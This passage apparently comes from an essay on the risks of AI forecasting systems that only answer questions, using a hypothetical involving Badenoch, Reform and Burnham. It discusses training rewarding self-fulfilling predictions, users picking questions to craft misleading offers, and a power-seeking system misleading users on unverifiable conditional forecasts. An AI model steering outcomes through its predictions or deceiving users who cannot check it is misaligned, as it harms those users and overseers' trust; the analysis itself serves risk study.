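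Some developers might instead build a system that models people but can only answer questions. It could not send messages or make deals, but its forecasts, if published, could still influence people and change outcomes. If it learned from events that were already over, its answers could not have affected them, so training could not have rewarded it for making its own predictions come true. Training on live questions could reward this if enough people acted on the answers.

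If a system only answers questions, its users still choose what to ask. Badenoch's advisers could ask how likely Reform is to accept each version of an offer, then send the most promising one. The system would make the same kind of forecast whether they were looking for honest terms that both parties would like or a misleading message that Reform would believe. Garrabrant's problem then applies to the users as well, because someone reading their questions may not be able to tell what they plan to do with the answers.

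Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also raises the possibility that a system seeking power could mislead its users when they can't check its answers. Misleading them is harder with short-term forecasts, because a developer can compare thousands of these with what happened. Badenoch can't check her conditional forecasts in the same way, because whether or not she makes the pact, she will never see what Burnham would have done if she had chosen differently.
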